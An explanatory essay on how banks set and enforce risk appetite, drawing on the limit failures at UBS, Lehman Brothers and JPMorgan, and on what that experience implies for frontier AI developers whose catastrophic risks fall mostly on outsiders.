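# Who should set the risk appetite for frontier AI when harms fall on outsiders

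## Risk appetite in banks and the question it raises for AI

Risk appetite is the amount and kinds of risk that a firm is willing to take to pursue its own aims. A bank's board of directors approves a written statement of how much the bank may lose and in which businesses, and managers turn the statement into limits for lenders and traders. A public supervisor examines the result, because a failing bank also hurts people outside it. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems now face a similar decision, and most of the harm in a disaster would fall on people who neither own those companies nor buy from them.

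Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its next model could meaningfully help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Most users would never ask for such help, and safeguards would stop many of those who did, but some chance of a mass-casualty event would remain. The company has to decide whether to keep training the model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. The danger changes with each step. Thieves can steal the model as soon as it exists, an insider can misuse it once staff have access, and release gives strangers access too. At each step someone decides, explicitly or by default, how small the chance of catastrophe must be before work goes ahead.

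### Models, risk, capital and supervision

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that count as frontier change as better ones appear. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a new model is released every few months and can quickly make earlier risk calculations obsolete.

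Risk combines the probability of a bad outcome with its severity, and multiplying the two loses information. A one-in-100 chance of losing €1 billion has the same average cost as a certain loss of €10 million, yet a bank that can easily absorb the smaller loss may not survive the larger one. Similarly, a yearly chance of one in 100,000 that an event kills a million people averages out at ten deaths a year, but that average doesn't show that a million people could die at once.

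Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and that the bank does not have to repay. For example, a bank might lend out €100, of which €92 came from depositors and €8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay €5, the shareholders' stake shrinks to €3 and the depositors lose nothing. If the loss is €10, the shareholders lose everything and the bank is €2 short of what it owes depositors.

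Banks also set aside provisions for the losses they expect in the ordinary course of business, and hold capital for the losses they do not expect. Training slides from APEC-FRTI (2014), a programme for financial regulators in the Asia-Pacific region, apply this distinction to one very risky loan. Provisions of 31,200 cover the expected loss, and a further 568,800 of capital, almost 57 percent of the outstanding loan, would cover every possible loss except those with less than a 1 percent chance of occurring. The 1 percent cut-off is a choice, because calculating the losses does not determine how strict it should be. A stricter cut-off would require more capital.

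Bank regulation consists of general rules, such as a minimum level of capital. In supervision, a public authority continuously examines individual banks and can order them to change what they do. Supervisors read a bank's internal reports, interview its directors and staff, carry out inspections and form a judgement about the bank.

### What the terms mean

The standard vocabulary comes from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that works with national authorities and standard setters on financial stability. The Board announced the principles as part of its effort to supervise more intensively the firms that governments consider "too big to fail" (Financial Stability Board, 2013). Two years earlier, it had found that few institutions had a framework that they and their supervisors could act on and measure,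 and that even the key terms varied between countries and within single firms.

An invented bank helps to keep the terms apart. It has €10 billion of capital, and its supervisor requires at least €8 billion.

Risk capacity is the most risk the bank can take, given its present resources, before it breaches a constraint. The Financial Stability Board includes constraints set by required capital, liquidity needs (enough ready cash to meet withdrawals and other payments), the quality of the bank's systems and staff, and its obligations to depositors, shareholders and others. On capital alone, the invented bank can lose €2 billion before it breaches its capital requirement.

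Risk appetite is the total level and the types of risk that a bank is willing to take, within its capacity, to achieve its strategy and business plan. The invented bank's board decides that the chance of losing more than €1 billion in a year must be at most one in 100. It could have set the limit closer to €2 billion, but it prefers to keep a margin, partly because its estimate of the losses in a one-in-100 year may be wrong.

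The risk appetite statement records that decision in writing. It contains numbers, expressed relative to earnings, capital or liquidity, and written statements about risks that are hard to measure, such as damage to reputation, money laundering and unethical practices. For example, a bank may write that it will not accept customers whose source of wealth it cannot establish, without giving a probability.

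Risk limits are measurable ceilings that divide the total among business lines, subsidiaries and kinds of risk. They are based on assumptions about what might happen as well as on past losses. The risk profile is an assessment of the bank's actual exposures at a point in time, before and, where appropriate, after counting whatever reduces them. If the invented bank's risk staff estimate on 30 June that the bank would lose €900 million in a one-in-100 year, its risk profile is within its appetite, which is within its capacity.

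A risk appetite framework consists of the statement, limits, roles and controls. The Financial Stability Board excludes the models that measure risk from its definition and refers readers to separate guidance. The framework therefore relies on the firm having another way to estimate its losses reasonably well.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the main international standard setter for bank regulation, included the same ideas in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). The current wording is in *Corporate governance* (2026), a chapter of the Committee's consolidated text. *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026) explains that the consolidation was not meant to add new expectations, and that the Committee's decisions have no legal force until national authorities give effect to them. The Committee's definition of risk appetite usefully adds that a bank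 must decide in advance how much risk it is willing to take, so a level worked out after a loss does not count.

### How a framework runs

A bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer develop the risk appetite statement together, and the board of directors approves it. The Financial Stability Board observed that in some institutions senior management approved the statement and the board merely "received" or "noted" it. Boards that approved the statement themselves tended to understand their institution's risk appetite better. The Financial Stability Board advises supervisors to check minutes and board papers for signs that directors rubber-stamped a recommendation. A bank's board also has to ensure that business plans, acquisitions and pay are consistent with the statement, because traders have a reason to exceed a risk limit if their bonuses depend on it.

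Executives then turn the board's total into limits for each business. A good limit is specific, measurable and simple enough to monitor. The Financial Stability Board adds that a bank may look at market practice but should not base its limits strictly on those of its peers or just adopt the regulatory maximum. Executives must also consider how risks in different businesses interact, because two exposures that look modest separately can produce a large loss if the same event hits both.

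The business lines that lend and trade work within the limits. They are responsible for the risks they take and must promptly report any breach to the chief risk officer and senior management. A separate risk management function measures exposures across the bank, compares them with the limits, runs an early-warning system and challenges decisions that create large risks.

The Basel Committee gives detailed guidance on keeping the risk management function independent. Risk managers should not be involved in generating revenue. The chief risk officer should in principle hold no other executive post, should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and should be able to meet with either without executive directors present. If a bank removes its chief risk officer, it should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A risk manager who depends on the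 goodwill of the people under scrutiny will find it hard to tell them to stop, and these rules are meant to reduce that dependence.

Internal audit tests whether the framework works. Auditors check whether staff properly identified, escalated and reported breaches, whether the limits and measurement methods were sound, and whether the framework affected decisions about pay and strategy. They report to the board, and they may not help design or run the controls they later examine.

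Bankers call this division of duties the "three lines of defence". The first line is the business units that take risks. The second is the risk management function and the compliance function, which checks that the bank obeys laws and its own policies. The third is internal audit. The idea is that the people who earn money from a risk should not be the only ones to measure it, and that those who measure it should not be the final judges of their own work. But everyone in the three lines works for the same bank and ultimately answers to the same board. So although they can tell the board that the bank has exceeded its risk appetite, they are less well placed to say that the appetite itself was too large for people outside the bank.

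The Financial Stability Board expects supervisors to discuss with a bank any changes to its risk appetite framework, breaches of its limits and material risks that the framework misses. Supervisors can ask directors how the stated appetite influenced a particular decision, which is harder to answer than whether a statement exists. Under the Basel Committee's principles, supervisors should be able to compel changes in a bank's policies, board or senior management, and to impose sanctions where necessary. They should set a timetable for fixing problems and take stronger action if the bank misses it.

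Public authorities set a bank's capital requirement, which largely determines how much risk the bank can take. The board then chooses its risk appetite within that limit, and its choice must also meet supervisory expectations. The Basel Committee notes that boards may include an expression of risk appetite in their capital planning principles, alongside the balance between reinvesting capital and paying returns to shareholders. A board that wants to take more risk can therefore do so by holding more capital, at the shareholders' expense.

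### From the boardroom to a trading desk

The World Economic Forum's *Why bank boards should set risk appetites* (2014) proposes building the risk appetite statement around a measure of forward-looking risk of loss, not actual loss alone. The risk function would be responsible for ensuring that limits across the bank, taken together, are consistent with the statement. The invented bank shows how the limits are added up.

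The bank's board has accepted a one-in-100 chance of losing more than €1 billion in a year. Executives measure each business in the same way, by the loss it should exceed in only one year in 100. They set limits of €750 million for lending, €300 million for trading, and €150 million for operational failures such as fraud and computer breakdowns. These limits add up to €1.2 billion, more than the board allowed, but the three businesses are unlikely to have their worst years together. The risk function relies on this when it estimates that, with every limit fully used, the whole bank's one-in-100 loss would be €950 million, which is within what the board accepted. If all three had their bad year together, the bank could lose €1.2 billion even though each business had stayed within its limit.

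The head of trading divides the €300 million among several desks, and the desk that trades government bonds gets €60 million. Traders need a limit they can use each day, so the risk function converts the yearly figure into a daily one. If gains and losses on different days are independent, average zero and have a similar spread, potential loss grows with the square root of time. With about 250 trading days in a year, the daily limit is €60 million divided by the square root of 250, or roughly €3.8 million. The desk should lose more than that on only one day in 100.

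One more step turns the board's statement about a bad year into a number the trader can control. Bond prices fall when yields, the returns that investors demand, go up. The risk function estimates that on a one-in-100 bad day yields rise by 0.19 percentage points, or 19 basis points. Dividing €3.8 million by 19 gives €200,000, so the desk may hold any combination of bonds that would lose no more than €200,000 for each basis point rise in yields.

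Now suppose the trader buys more bonds and the figure on the screen reaches €260,000. A one-in-100 day would cost about €4.9 million, well over the limit, although the desk has not lost anything yet. The risk function's monitoring system flags the breach, and the head of the desk must report it to the chief risk officer and senior management. The desk usually responds by selling bonds until the exposure is back under €200,000, or by hedging it with a position that gains when the bonds lose value.

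The bank may also let the position exceed its limit temporarily. The Basel Committee allows this if the risk function reports material exemptions to the board and keeps monitoring the position. If the business wants a permanently higher limit, the bank has to raise its capacity, reduce risk in another business or reassign an unused limit.

How far up a breach is reported depends on its size. In yearly terms, the desk's exposure has grown from €60 million to about €78 million. This breaks the desk's limit, but even if the whole €18 million is added to the bank's overall profile of €900 million, the bank stays within the board's risk appetite of €1 billion. If the breach had threatened to push the bank over that amount, the chief risk officer would have had to report it promptly to the chief executive and the board, and the chief executive's policy on serious breaches would have determined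 when the supervisor was told.

The trader may still face discipline or a smaller bonus, since the Basel Committee wants banks to adjust variable pay for breaches of risk limits. Months later, internal auditors may pick this case and check how long the alarm took to reach the right person.

A bank can also exceed its risk appetite without any employee doing anything differently. If markets become twice as volatile, a one-in-100 day means a rise of 38 basis points, and a desk at its permitted €200,000 per basis point now stands to lose €7.6 million. If estimated losses doubled across the whole bank, its risk profile would rise from €900 million to €1.8 billion, far past its appetite and close to its €2 billion capacity. The Financial Stability Board favors measurable limits partly because they can keep a bank from unknowingly exceeding its capacity as conditions change. They do so only if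 somebody updates the measurements in time.

### Appetite and tolerance

Many people use "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably. The Financial Stability Board noticed that authors gave the terms slightly different meanings and, for simplicity, dropped "tolerance" from its principles. Merging the terms does little harm for a bank's internal purposes, but it does more when one party takes the risk and another bears it. Appetite is then how much risk the risk-taker wants, and tolerance is the most risk that the people who bear it, or a body acting for them, will put up with.

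Supervisors have met a version of this distinction in their own work. ECB Banking Supervision's *Supervisors’ risk tolerance* (2023) introduced a framework to help staff of the European Central Bank concentrate on the weaknesses that matter most at each bank, which means accepting that they will examine other matters less closely. Balan and Zamil (2026), in *Acting under uncertainty*, explain why the ECB calls this tolerance: a supervisor does not pursue risk as a bank does and only settles how much remaining risk to accept. Canada's banking supervisor calls its own framework a risk appetite framework, and Balan and Zamil regard the terms, for a supervisor, as alternative ways of drawing the same boundary. (The risk in question is mainly that the supervisor itself misses a problem or acts too late, which is narrower than the public's tolerance for bank failures.)

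For banks, Balan and Zamil acknowledge that the difference can matter economically, because a higher appetite may bring higher expected returns. Those who collect the returns therefore have a reason to want more risk, which people outside the firm who can only lose from it do not share.

In a bank, the people who take risks and the people who bear them are partly the same. Shareholders own the bank and receive its profits, and their capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If the invented bank has its one-in-100 year and loses €1 billion, the whole sum comes out of the shareholders' €10 billion. The board that chose the risk appetite owes a duty to the shareholders, who can sell their shares or vote for other directors if they dislike the result.

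The overlap is only partial, because losses that exceed the capital fall on depositors or whoever insures the deposits, and a bank can damage its borrowers and other banks well before that point. The Basel Committee puts depositors' interests ahead of shareholders', particularly in retail banks. The required €8 billion can be read as a rough public statement of how much risk is tolerable, made on behalf of people who have no seat on the board.

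With frontier AI, the owners may not be the first to bear losses. AI Frontiers points out that if a terrorist uses a model to develop a bioweapon, society at large bears the harm rather than the developer, whereas most risk management techniques evolved to protect a particular person or company. Shareholders' capital cannot absorb deaths as it absorbs financial losses. Shareholders may also lose money through lawsuits or the company's collapse, but this reduces the victims' loss only so far as it pays for compensation that can help them. The shareholders' loss is also limited, since investors in an ordinary company can lose no more than they put in, however many people die.

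Some AI risks are more like a bank's, in that the developer bears part of the harm. When a model gives a paying customer poor answers, the customer leaves and the developer soon loses revenue. A worldwide catastrophe would endanger the developer's directors, staff and investors along with everyone else, which presumably gives them some reason to be careful. But they would be a few people among billions, and unlike nearly all the others, they would have stood to gain if things had gone well.

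The banking definitions do not fill this gap on their own. The Financial Stability Board asks a bank to set its risk appetite with regard to its customers' interests, its duty to shareholders, and capital and other regulatory requirements. People who are neither customers nor shareholders are covered mainly by the regulatory requirements. An AI developer that copied this list in a country with no such requirements could leave those people out altogether. If it also measured its risk capacity by its capital and cash, it might conclude that it could take a risk that the people exposed to it would refuse.

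## When a firm's own limit does not hold

A written risk appetite protects nobody unless the firm follows it when that costs money. A limit binds if reaching it changes what the firm does. When the invented bank's bond trader sells bonds because the screen shows €260,000, which is over the limit, the limit binds. It does not bind if the trader keeps the bonds, or if the head of trading raises the limit to €300,000 so that the trader can keep them. The bank then carries the same risk as it would with no limit.

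A firm's own limit can fail in several ways. Sometimes nobody has set a limit on the exposure that matters. Managers may raise a limit once they reach it, or change how they measure the risk so that the same position no longer counts as a breach. They may leave a whole class of exposures out of the measurement, and occasionally they ignore the breach. UBS, Lehman Brothers and JPMorgan all had large risk departments, and together they did all of these things between 2006 and 2012.

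### UBS and the missing limit

UBS, a Swiss bank, lost heavily on securities tied to American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press summary of the bank's report to shareholders, puts the subprime write-downs at $18.7 billion for 2007. UBS wrote down another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008.

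UBS did have limits, many of which used value at risk (VaR), the usual name for loss estimates like the invented bank's one-in-100 figures. VaR usually relies on past price movements, and the prices of the top-rated mortgage securities UBS was accumulating had barely moved. UBS could therefore hold tens of billions of dollars' worth of them without VaR showing much risk.

A simple cap on the total amount would have caught this. But UBS acknowledged in its April 2008 report to shareholders that its investment bank had not treated the size of its balance sheet as a limit. Management did not set top-down hard limits for each business line until the third and fourth quarters of 2007, after the market had turned.

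UBS launched an in-house investment unit, Dillon Read Capital Management, in June 2006, and within six months people inside the bank were raising concerns about its performance. Without a limit, nobody has a duty to act on such concerns.

The missing limit would also have had to cover more than subprime loans. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008), which investigated the losses, described how the trouble spread from subprime mortgages to the rest of the American housing market, and then to securities backed by car loans, credit card debt and student loans.

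### Lehman Brothers raises its limit

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, had the firm-wide limit that UBS lacked and called it a risk appetite limit. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner, told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010) that Lehman was the only investment bank to measure its risk appetite, meaning the amount it could expect to lose and still earn a minimum profit. Lehman compared its exposure with the limit every day and told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the limit was a "binding constraint on its risk-taking".

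Lehman had traditionally bought mortgages and loans to package and sell on. In 2006 its executives decided to keep more investments on the bank's own books, mainly commercial property, private equity and loans to heavily indebted companies. These could bring higher profits but would be hard to sell in a downturn. The firm-wide limit was too low for this plan, and Lehman raised it three times in a little over a year.

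| Date | Change in the firm-wide limit | How Lehman made the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2006, for the 2007 financial year | $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion | The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. The final figure was a compromise with other senior managers, who told the board in January 2007. |
| 7 September 2007 | $3.3 billion to $3.5 billion | Lehman was already over the old limit. Ten days earlier, Antoncic had written that the question was still open, because revenue might slow. |
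| 14 January 2008 | $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion | Management backdated the increase to 3 December 2007, which removed every breach of the firm-wide limit from that date on. |

Much of the pressure came from Lehman's commitment in May 2007 to buy Archstone, a company that owned apartment buildings. Lehman's share included $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", a temporary ownership stake that it hoped to resell quickly. Executives knew beforehand that the deal would take the firm over its limit. Yet the daily calculation left out Archstone for almost three months, because the risk managers' first estimates varied too much for them to settle on a figure. When they added it on 13 August, it became clear that Lehman had been over its limit for much of the summer.

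Lehman's board learned late that the firm had exceeded its own risk limit. On 11 September 2007, managers told the board's finance and risk committee that the firm was within the limit. That was true of the August average, but that day Lehman was $97 million over a limit it had raised four days earlier. The directors first heard of a breach on 15 October. Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer, had removed the limit from the chart they normally saw because he preferred to explain the excess aloud. He gave them September's average, $3.7 billion, but the figure that day was $4.269 billion, 22 percent over the limit.

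Several directors later said they would have wanted to know how large the breach was and how long it had lasted, but none said knowing this would have changed their minds. They had agreed with the growth strategy from the start. Better reporting would have given them a chance to object, but they probably would not have taken it.

The increase of January 2008 is the hardest to defend. Lehman's formula tied the limit to expected revenue, on the reasoning that a more profitable firm can absorb larger losses. Management assumed revenue of $21 billion for 2008, up 9 percent in the middle of a credit crisis, when outside analysts expected about $19.2 billion. It also changed other assumptions in the formula. The examiner's financial advisers calculated that the previous year's assumptions would have produced a limit of about $2.5 billion, $1 billion below the existing one. Management instead raised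 the limit by half a billion dollars.

Lehman also had a limit on single transactions, but in late 2006 the executives stopped enforcing it on loans to indebted companies because it had cost the firm business. Antoncic and Alex Kirk, the head of the credit business, wanted to keep it. The firm's president, its head of investment banking and its chief executive, Richard Fuld, overruled them. Valukas told Congress that by July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the limit.

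That month some executives began to worry that the firm could not fund everything it had promised. One of them, Ian Lowitt, wrote to a colleague that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

### What the stress tests left out

A stress test estimates how much a firm would lose in a specified disaster, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. Lehman ran 13 or 14 such scenarios every month and reported the results to regulators and, periodically, to its board. But the tests covered mainly securities that traded regularly. They excluded most of its commercial property and private equity and, until late 2007, the loans it had promised but not yet paid out.

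Leaving out property and private equity was defensible when Lehman designed the tests in about 2005. The bank owned little of either, and a test of sudden price movements doesn't suit assets that seldom trade. The SEC knew of the exclusion and accepted it as normal practice. But Lehman then spent two years buying the kinds of asset that its tests excluded. It seems to have left out the promised loans by accident.

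In 2008 Lehman's risk staff ran experimental tests that included assets the regular tests left out. One showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which $2 billion came from positions the regular tests covered. Another showed $13.4 billion, with $2.5 billion from those positions. The omitted assets accounted for about four-fifths of the possible loss in each test. The risk staff never showed these results to senior management, and by then the bank had owned the assets for a long time.

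An omission like this is harder to notice than a raised limit, because no report shows a breach. In January 2008, directors received papers saying that the tests excluded property and private equity, but none of those the examiner asked remembered noticing. Valukas called the tests meaningless at best and, at worst, misleading because they gave false comfort.

### JPMorgan changes its risk model

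In July 2007, Lehman's staff had also proposed two changes that would have reduced the number of breaches without changing the loans themselves. The first would have left the risk of a borrower's default out of the calculation for large loans, halving the estimated loss on each. The second would have raised the limit from $250 million to $400 million. The estimated loss on the largest loan would have dropped from $2.09 billion to about $1.05 billion, and only nine loans would still have been over the limit.

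JPMorgan, the largest American bank, made a change of this kind in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office managed money that the bank had not lent out. The office's traders in London built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The position lost at least $6.2 billion and became known as the "London whale", after a trader whose bets were large enough to move the market. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened to the limits.

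In January 2012 the position pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Before the end of the month, the Chief Investment Office adopted a new VaR model that cut its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach and gave the traders room to buy more.

The Chief Investment Office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Staff reported the breaches to managers, risk personnel and traders, as the rules required. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the breaches "were largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit". The office also had no concentration limit, which would have capped the size of any single bet.

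The argument for the new model was that the old one overstated the risk, as the bank's analysts had concluded and as a model can do. But traders and risk staff in the office often attacked measures that showed high risk and proposed changes that lowered the result. Nobody seems to have pressed as hard for a correction that would raise it.

JPMorgan withdrew the model in May 2012, after the losses became public, and four months later revised its method again in a way that lowered the bank's overall VaR by 20 percent. By April 2013 it was using at least its fourth model for these positions since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). The bank explained that the latest change made its treatment consistent with similar products elsewhere in the firm. That may be a perfectly good reason, but after four models in 15 months an outsider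 could hardly tell whether the risk had gone down or only the estimate. (Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had also changed a model's assumptions when the results showed too much risk, and banks that use internal models to calculate their required capital have a similar temptation.)

### How common the problem was

Supervisors who reviewed the industry after 2007 found that the underlying weakness was widespread, though they rarely named firms. This suggests that the three spectacular cases were not exceptions.

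The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank supervisors from several countries, published its first review in March 2008, before the worst months of the financial crisis. *Risk governance in a new era* (ViewPoints, 2009) reports that the group expected financial institutions to face growing pressure to understand, measure and reduce their risks, and calls that expectation a considerable understatement in hindsight.

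The group was more direct a year and a half later, when *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) criticised boards and senior managers who had failed to set, measure and keep to a level of risk acceptable to the firm. It also found a gap between the risks firms took and the risks their boards believed the firms were taking. The review, by supervisors from seven countries, drew on interviews and firms' self-assessments. It listed ten areas that needed considerable work, beginning with board direction and the articulation of risk appetite.

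A third report, *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010), followed up on two of those weaknesses. Most firms had made progress on their frameworks, but the group thought they still had a good deal to do. The two subjects are connected, because a board can't keep to a limit if the bank's computers take weeks to add up its exposures.

By 2013, banks had had five years since the financial crisis to improve. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013) noted that before the crisis many boards had directors with little experience of finance and limited understanding of the institutions they led. It found that national authorities had since strengthened their oversight, but that firms' progress on risk appetite frameworks was uneven and important gaps remained. JWG, a firm that follows financial regulation, reported that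 nearly half of the companies surveyed did not meet the fundamental criteria for sound risk governance.

Many firms nonetheless followed more advanced practices than their national supervisors had set out in guidance, according to MLex's *Financial Stability Board* (2013), a summary of the same review. But the review mostly examined whether firms had the right structures, and Lehman would have done respectably on that. Valukas considered Lehman's procedures adequate and its risk models accurate, and concluded that management had chosen to disregard them.

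### Whether strong risk departments help

If banks with powerful risk managers took less risk, a firm might make its own limits hold through better organisation. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (parent companies that own one or more banks) to build a Risk Management Index, which measures how strong and independent each company's risk management is. The index includes, for example, whether a bank has a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's.

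Banks that scored high on the index in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed, and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance*, extends the period to 1995–2010. Over those years, banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk (less exposure to rare but very large losses) and a higher return on assets in the next. During the crisis, high-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better share returns. These results suggest that caution did not have to cost shareholders money over the whole period, though it may well have done so in the boom years.

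These are correlations, and a board's caution could explain them. A cautious board is likely both to hire a powerful chief risk officer and to avoid subprime mortgages, so the bank would score well and lose little even if the risk officer never stopped a trade. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's incentives. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant trait but not of a change in attitude. If a new chief executive who dislikes risk strengthens the risk department and sells the riskiest assets, the two changes will appear together although neither caused the other.

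The Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed American financial regulation after the crisis, made a cleaner test possible. It requires bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. When the law compels a bank to appoint a risk officer, the appointment is not evidence of the bank's own caution. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used these thresholds in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* and found that neither the committee nor the officer had a causal effect on risk.

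The two findings are compatible. The law can require a bank to create a post, but it can't easily make the chief executive listen to whoever fills it, and Ellul and Yerramilli were trying to measure something closer to real influence. Lehman had an extensive risk staff and a chief risk officer, but in 2006 and 2007 its risk function reported to the head of a business line. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, someone at Lehman wrote that the function "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm". Strong risk departments probably help where the board wants them to. They are much less likely to restrain a firm whose leaders have already decided to take the risk.

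### Telling a sound revision from an evasion

The examiner also concluded that there was no good case against Lehman's officers or directors for exceeding the limits. Under the law of Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated, courts don't second-guess business decisions unless they were grossly negligent or made in bad faith. The risk limits were internal and voluntary, meant to help management think about risk, and management was legally free to override them.

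This legal conclusion describes any firm that sets its own limits. If the people who want to take a risk can also rewrite the limit, it records what they intended when they wrote it but does not constrain them afterwards. The record still has some value. Lehman's risk managers could argue from an agreed number, and an examiner could later show how far the firm had strayed from it. AI developers' safety frameworks may likewise fail to constrain them, because the companies write and revise the frameworks themselves.

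Revising a limit is sometimes justified. Suppose the invented bank's shareholders put in another €2 billion. Its capacity to absorb losses doubles from €2 billion to €4 billion, and the board could reasonably raise its risk appetite above €1 billion. Risk models also sometimes overstate risk, and a firm that finds such an error should be able to correct it. Rigid limits can even do harm. If market volatility doubles overnight and every bank must sell at once to get back under its limits, the sales will push prices down further. And a firm that knew it could never raise a limit would have good reason to set a very loose one at the start.

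Lehman's managers could have made a similar defence. They believed that higher revenue had increased the firm's capacity for risk, and they had expanded successfully during the downturn of 2001 and 2002, while competitors retreated. They were sincere enough to stake the firm on that belief, so people's sincerity in revising a limit is not much use for judging the revision.

The timing of a change is more informative. A bank that reconsiders its limit after raising fresh capital has a reason independent of any breach. Lehman raised its limit in September 2007 because it had already exceeded the old one, and JPMorgan brought in its new model while the old one was showing a breach. Either change could be a coincidence, but the firm should have to show that its reasons existed before it needed the change. Backdating a change, as Lehman did in January 2008, is very hard to reconcile with an honest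 revision.

It also helps to ask whether the same reasoning would ever lower the limit. Lehman's formula allowed more risk when revenue rose, so it should have allowed less when revenue was about to fall. Antoncic made this point in August 2007, but the limit still went up. A firm that changes its method can publish the old and new results side by side for a time. Lehman's results, $2.5 billion under the old method and $4 billion under the new, would have shown that the new assumptions accounted for all of its last increase. A firm can also hold its exposure steady during that time. The delay costs some profit if the revision is sound, but if it is not, the firm avoids adding to a position it may have to unwind.

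None of this works if the same executives apply the tests to themselves. Someone who does not gain from the extra risk has to see the comparison and be able to refuse that risk. The SEC received Lehman's risk figures every month and learned in October 2007 that the firm was more than 20 percent over its limit. According to Valukas, the SEC's only response was to ask whether Lehman had reported the breaches to the right people internally.

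## Harm to outsiders and the level of risk a firm will choose

A firm can stay within its own risk limit and still take too much risk. If its board sets the limit by weighing the owners' possible gains against their possible losses, it leaves out losses that fall on anyone else. The limit may then be rational for the owners but too high for people outside the firm, and better internal discipline will not correct that.

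### Who counts as an outsider

External harm is loss that falls on people who are neither owners nor customers of the firm and did not agree to bear it. A customer's loss from following an AI model's bad tax advice is not external harm, because the customer chose the product and can cancel it. Customers who cannot judge what they are buying have less protection, but they can still refuse to buy.

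Shareholders accept the risk of losing their whole investment in return for a share of the profits, and they pay less for shares that look riskier. Lenders charge interest for the risk that the firm will not repay them, and employees who know about a danger can ask for more pay or leave.

A person who catches a disease that a terrorist engineered with a model's help has had none of these choices. Some of the developer's subscribers may die in the same epidemic. Strictly speaking, they are not outsiders under the definition, but cancelling their subscriptions would not have protected them, so an estimate of the total harm has to include them.

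Economists usually treat losses from ordinary competition separately from harms such as an epidemic, where nobody makes a matching gain. When a translator's clients switch to an AI model, the translator loses income without having agreed to it, but the clients save much of that income.

### The probability at which a firm stops

Suppose a developer can either release a model or hold it back, and holding it back brings no gain or loss. Release brings a benefit *b* if things go well and a loss *L* if there is a disaster. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the average result of release is (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*. Release is better on average than holding back when this is above zero, which happens when *p* is below *b* / (*b* + *L*).

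That fraction is the developer's cut-off, assuming the developer cares only about the average result and loses the benefit if disaster strikes. If the developer kept the benefit either way, the cut-off would be *b* / *L*, which is almost the same when the loss is much larger than the benefit.

In a hypothetical case, a developer would gain $20 billion from a release, and society as a whole, including the developer, would gain $100 billion. A disaster would wipe out the developer's equity, which is the value of its owners' stake, worth $500 billion. The total harm, including the owners' loss, would be $10,000 billion.

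| Who decides | Gain counted ($ billion) | Loss counted ($ billion) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, which can lose only its equity | 20 | 500 | 3.8% |
| Society as a whole | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| A developer that must pay for all the harm | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

If the chance of disaster is 2 percent, the developer goes ahead because its expected gain is $9.6 billion, even though the expected loss to society as a whole is $102 billion.

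The developer's owners bear only 5 percent of the harm, which makes them more willing to take the risk, but they also receive only 20 percent of the gain, which makes them less willing. The first effect is larger here, so the developer's cut-off is too high. In general, a firm's cut-off is too high whenever its owners' share of the gain is greater than their share of the loss.

Making the developer pay for all the harm would remove only one of the distortions, because its owners would still receive only 20 percent of the gain. A developer that could pay $10,000 billion would refuse a release with a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, although society would gain $49.5 billion on average. To bring the developer's cut-off to society's 1 percent, its owners would have to face a loss of $2,000 billion, or 20 percent of the harm. A company worth $500 billion could not pay either amount.

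The 1 percent figure for society is only the level of risk at which gains and losses balance on average, once deaths are given a money value. A public body might accept much less risk, and the calculation does not settle whether anyone may impose the risk on people who have not consented to it.

### Losses larger than a firm's assets

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. It lets people invest in businesses that other people run without risking their own homes, and it also limits the loss they have to consider.

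Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a court award in full "judgment proof." Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million of assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose no more than $100 million.

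The utility may also spend too little on safety once it has built the plant. In the invented AI case, a safeguard that cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent would be worth $101 billion to society but only $5.2 billion to the developer, which would refuse to pay $10 billion for it.

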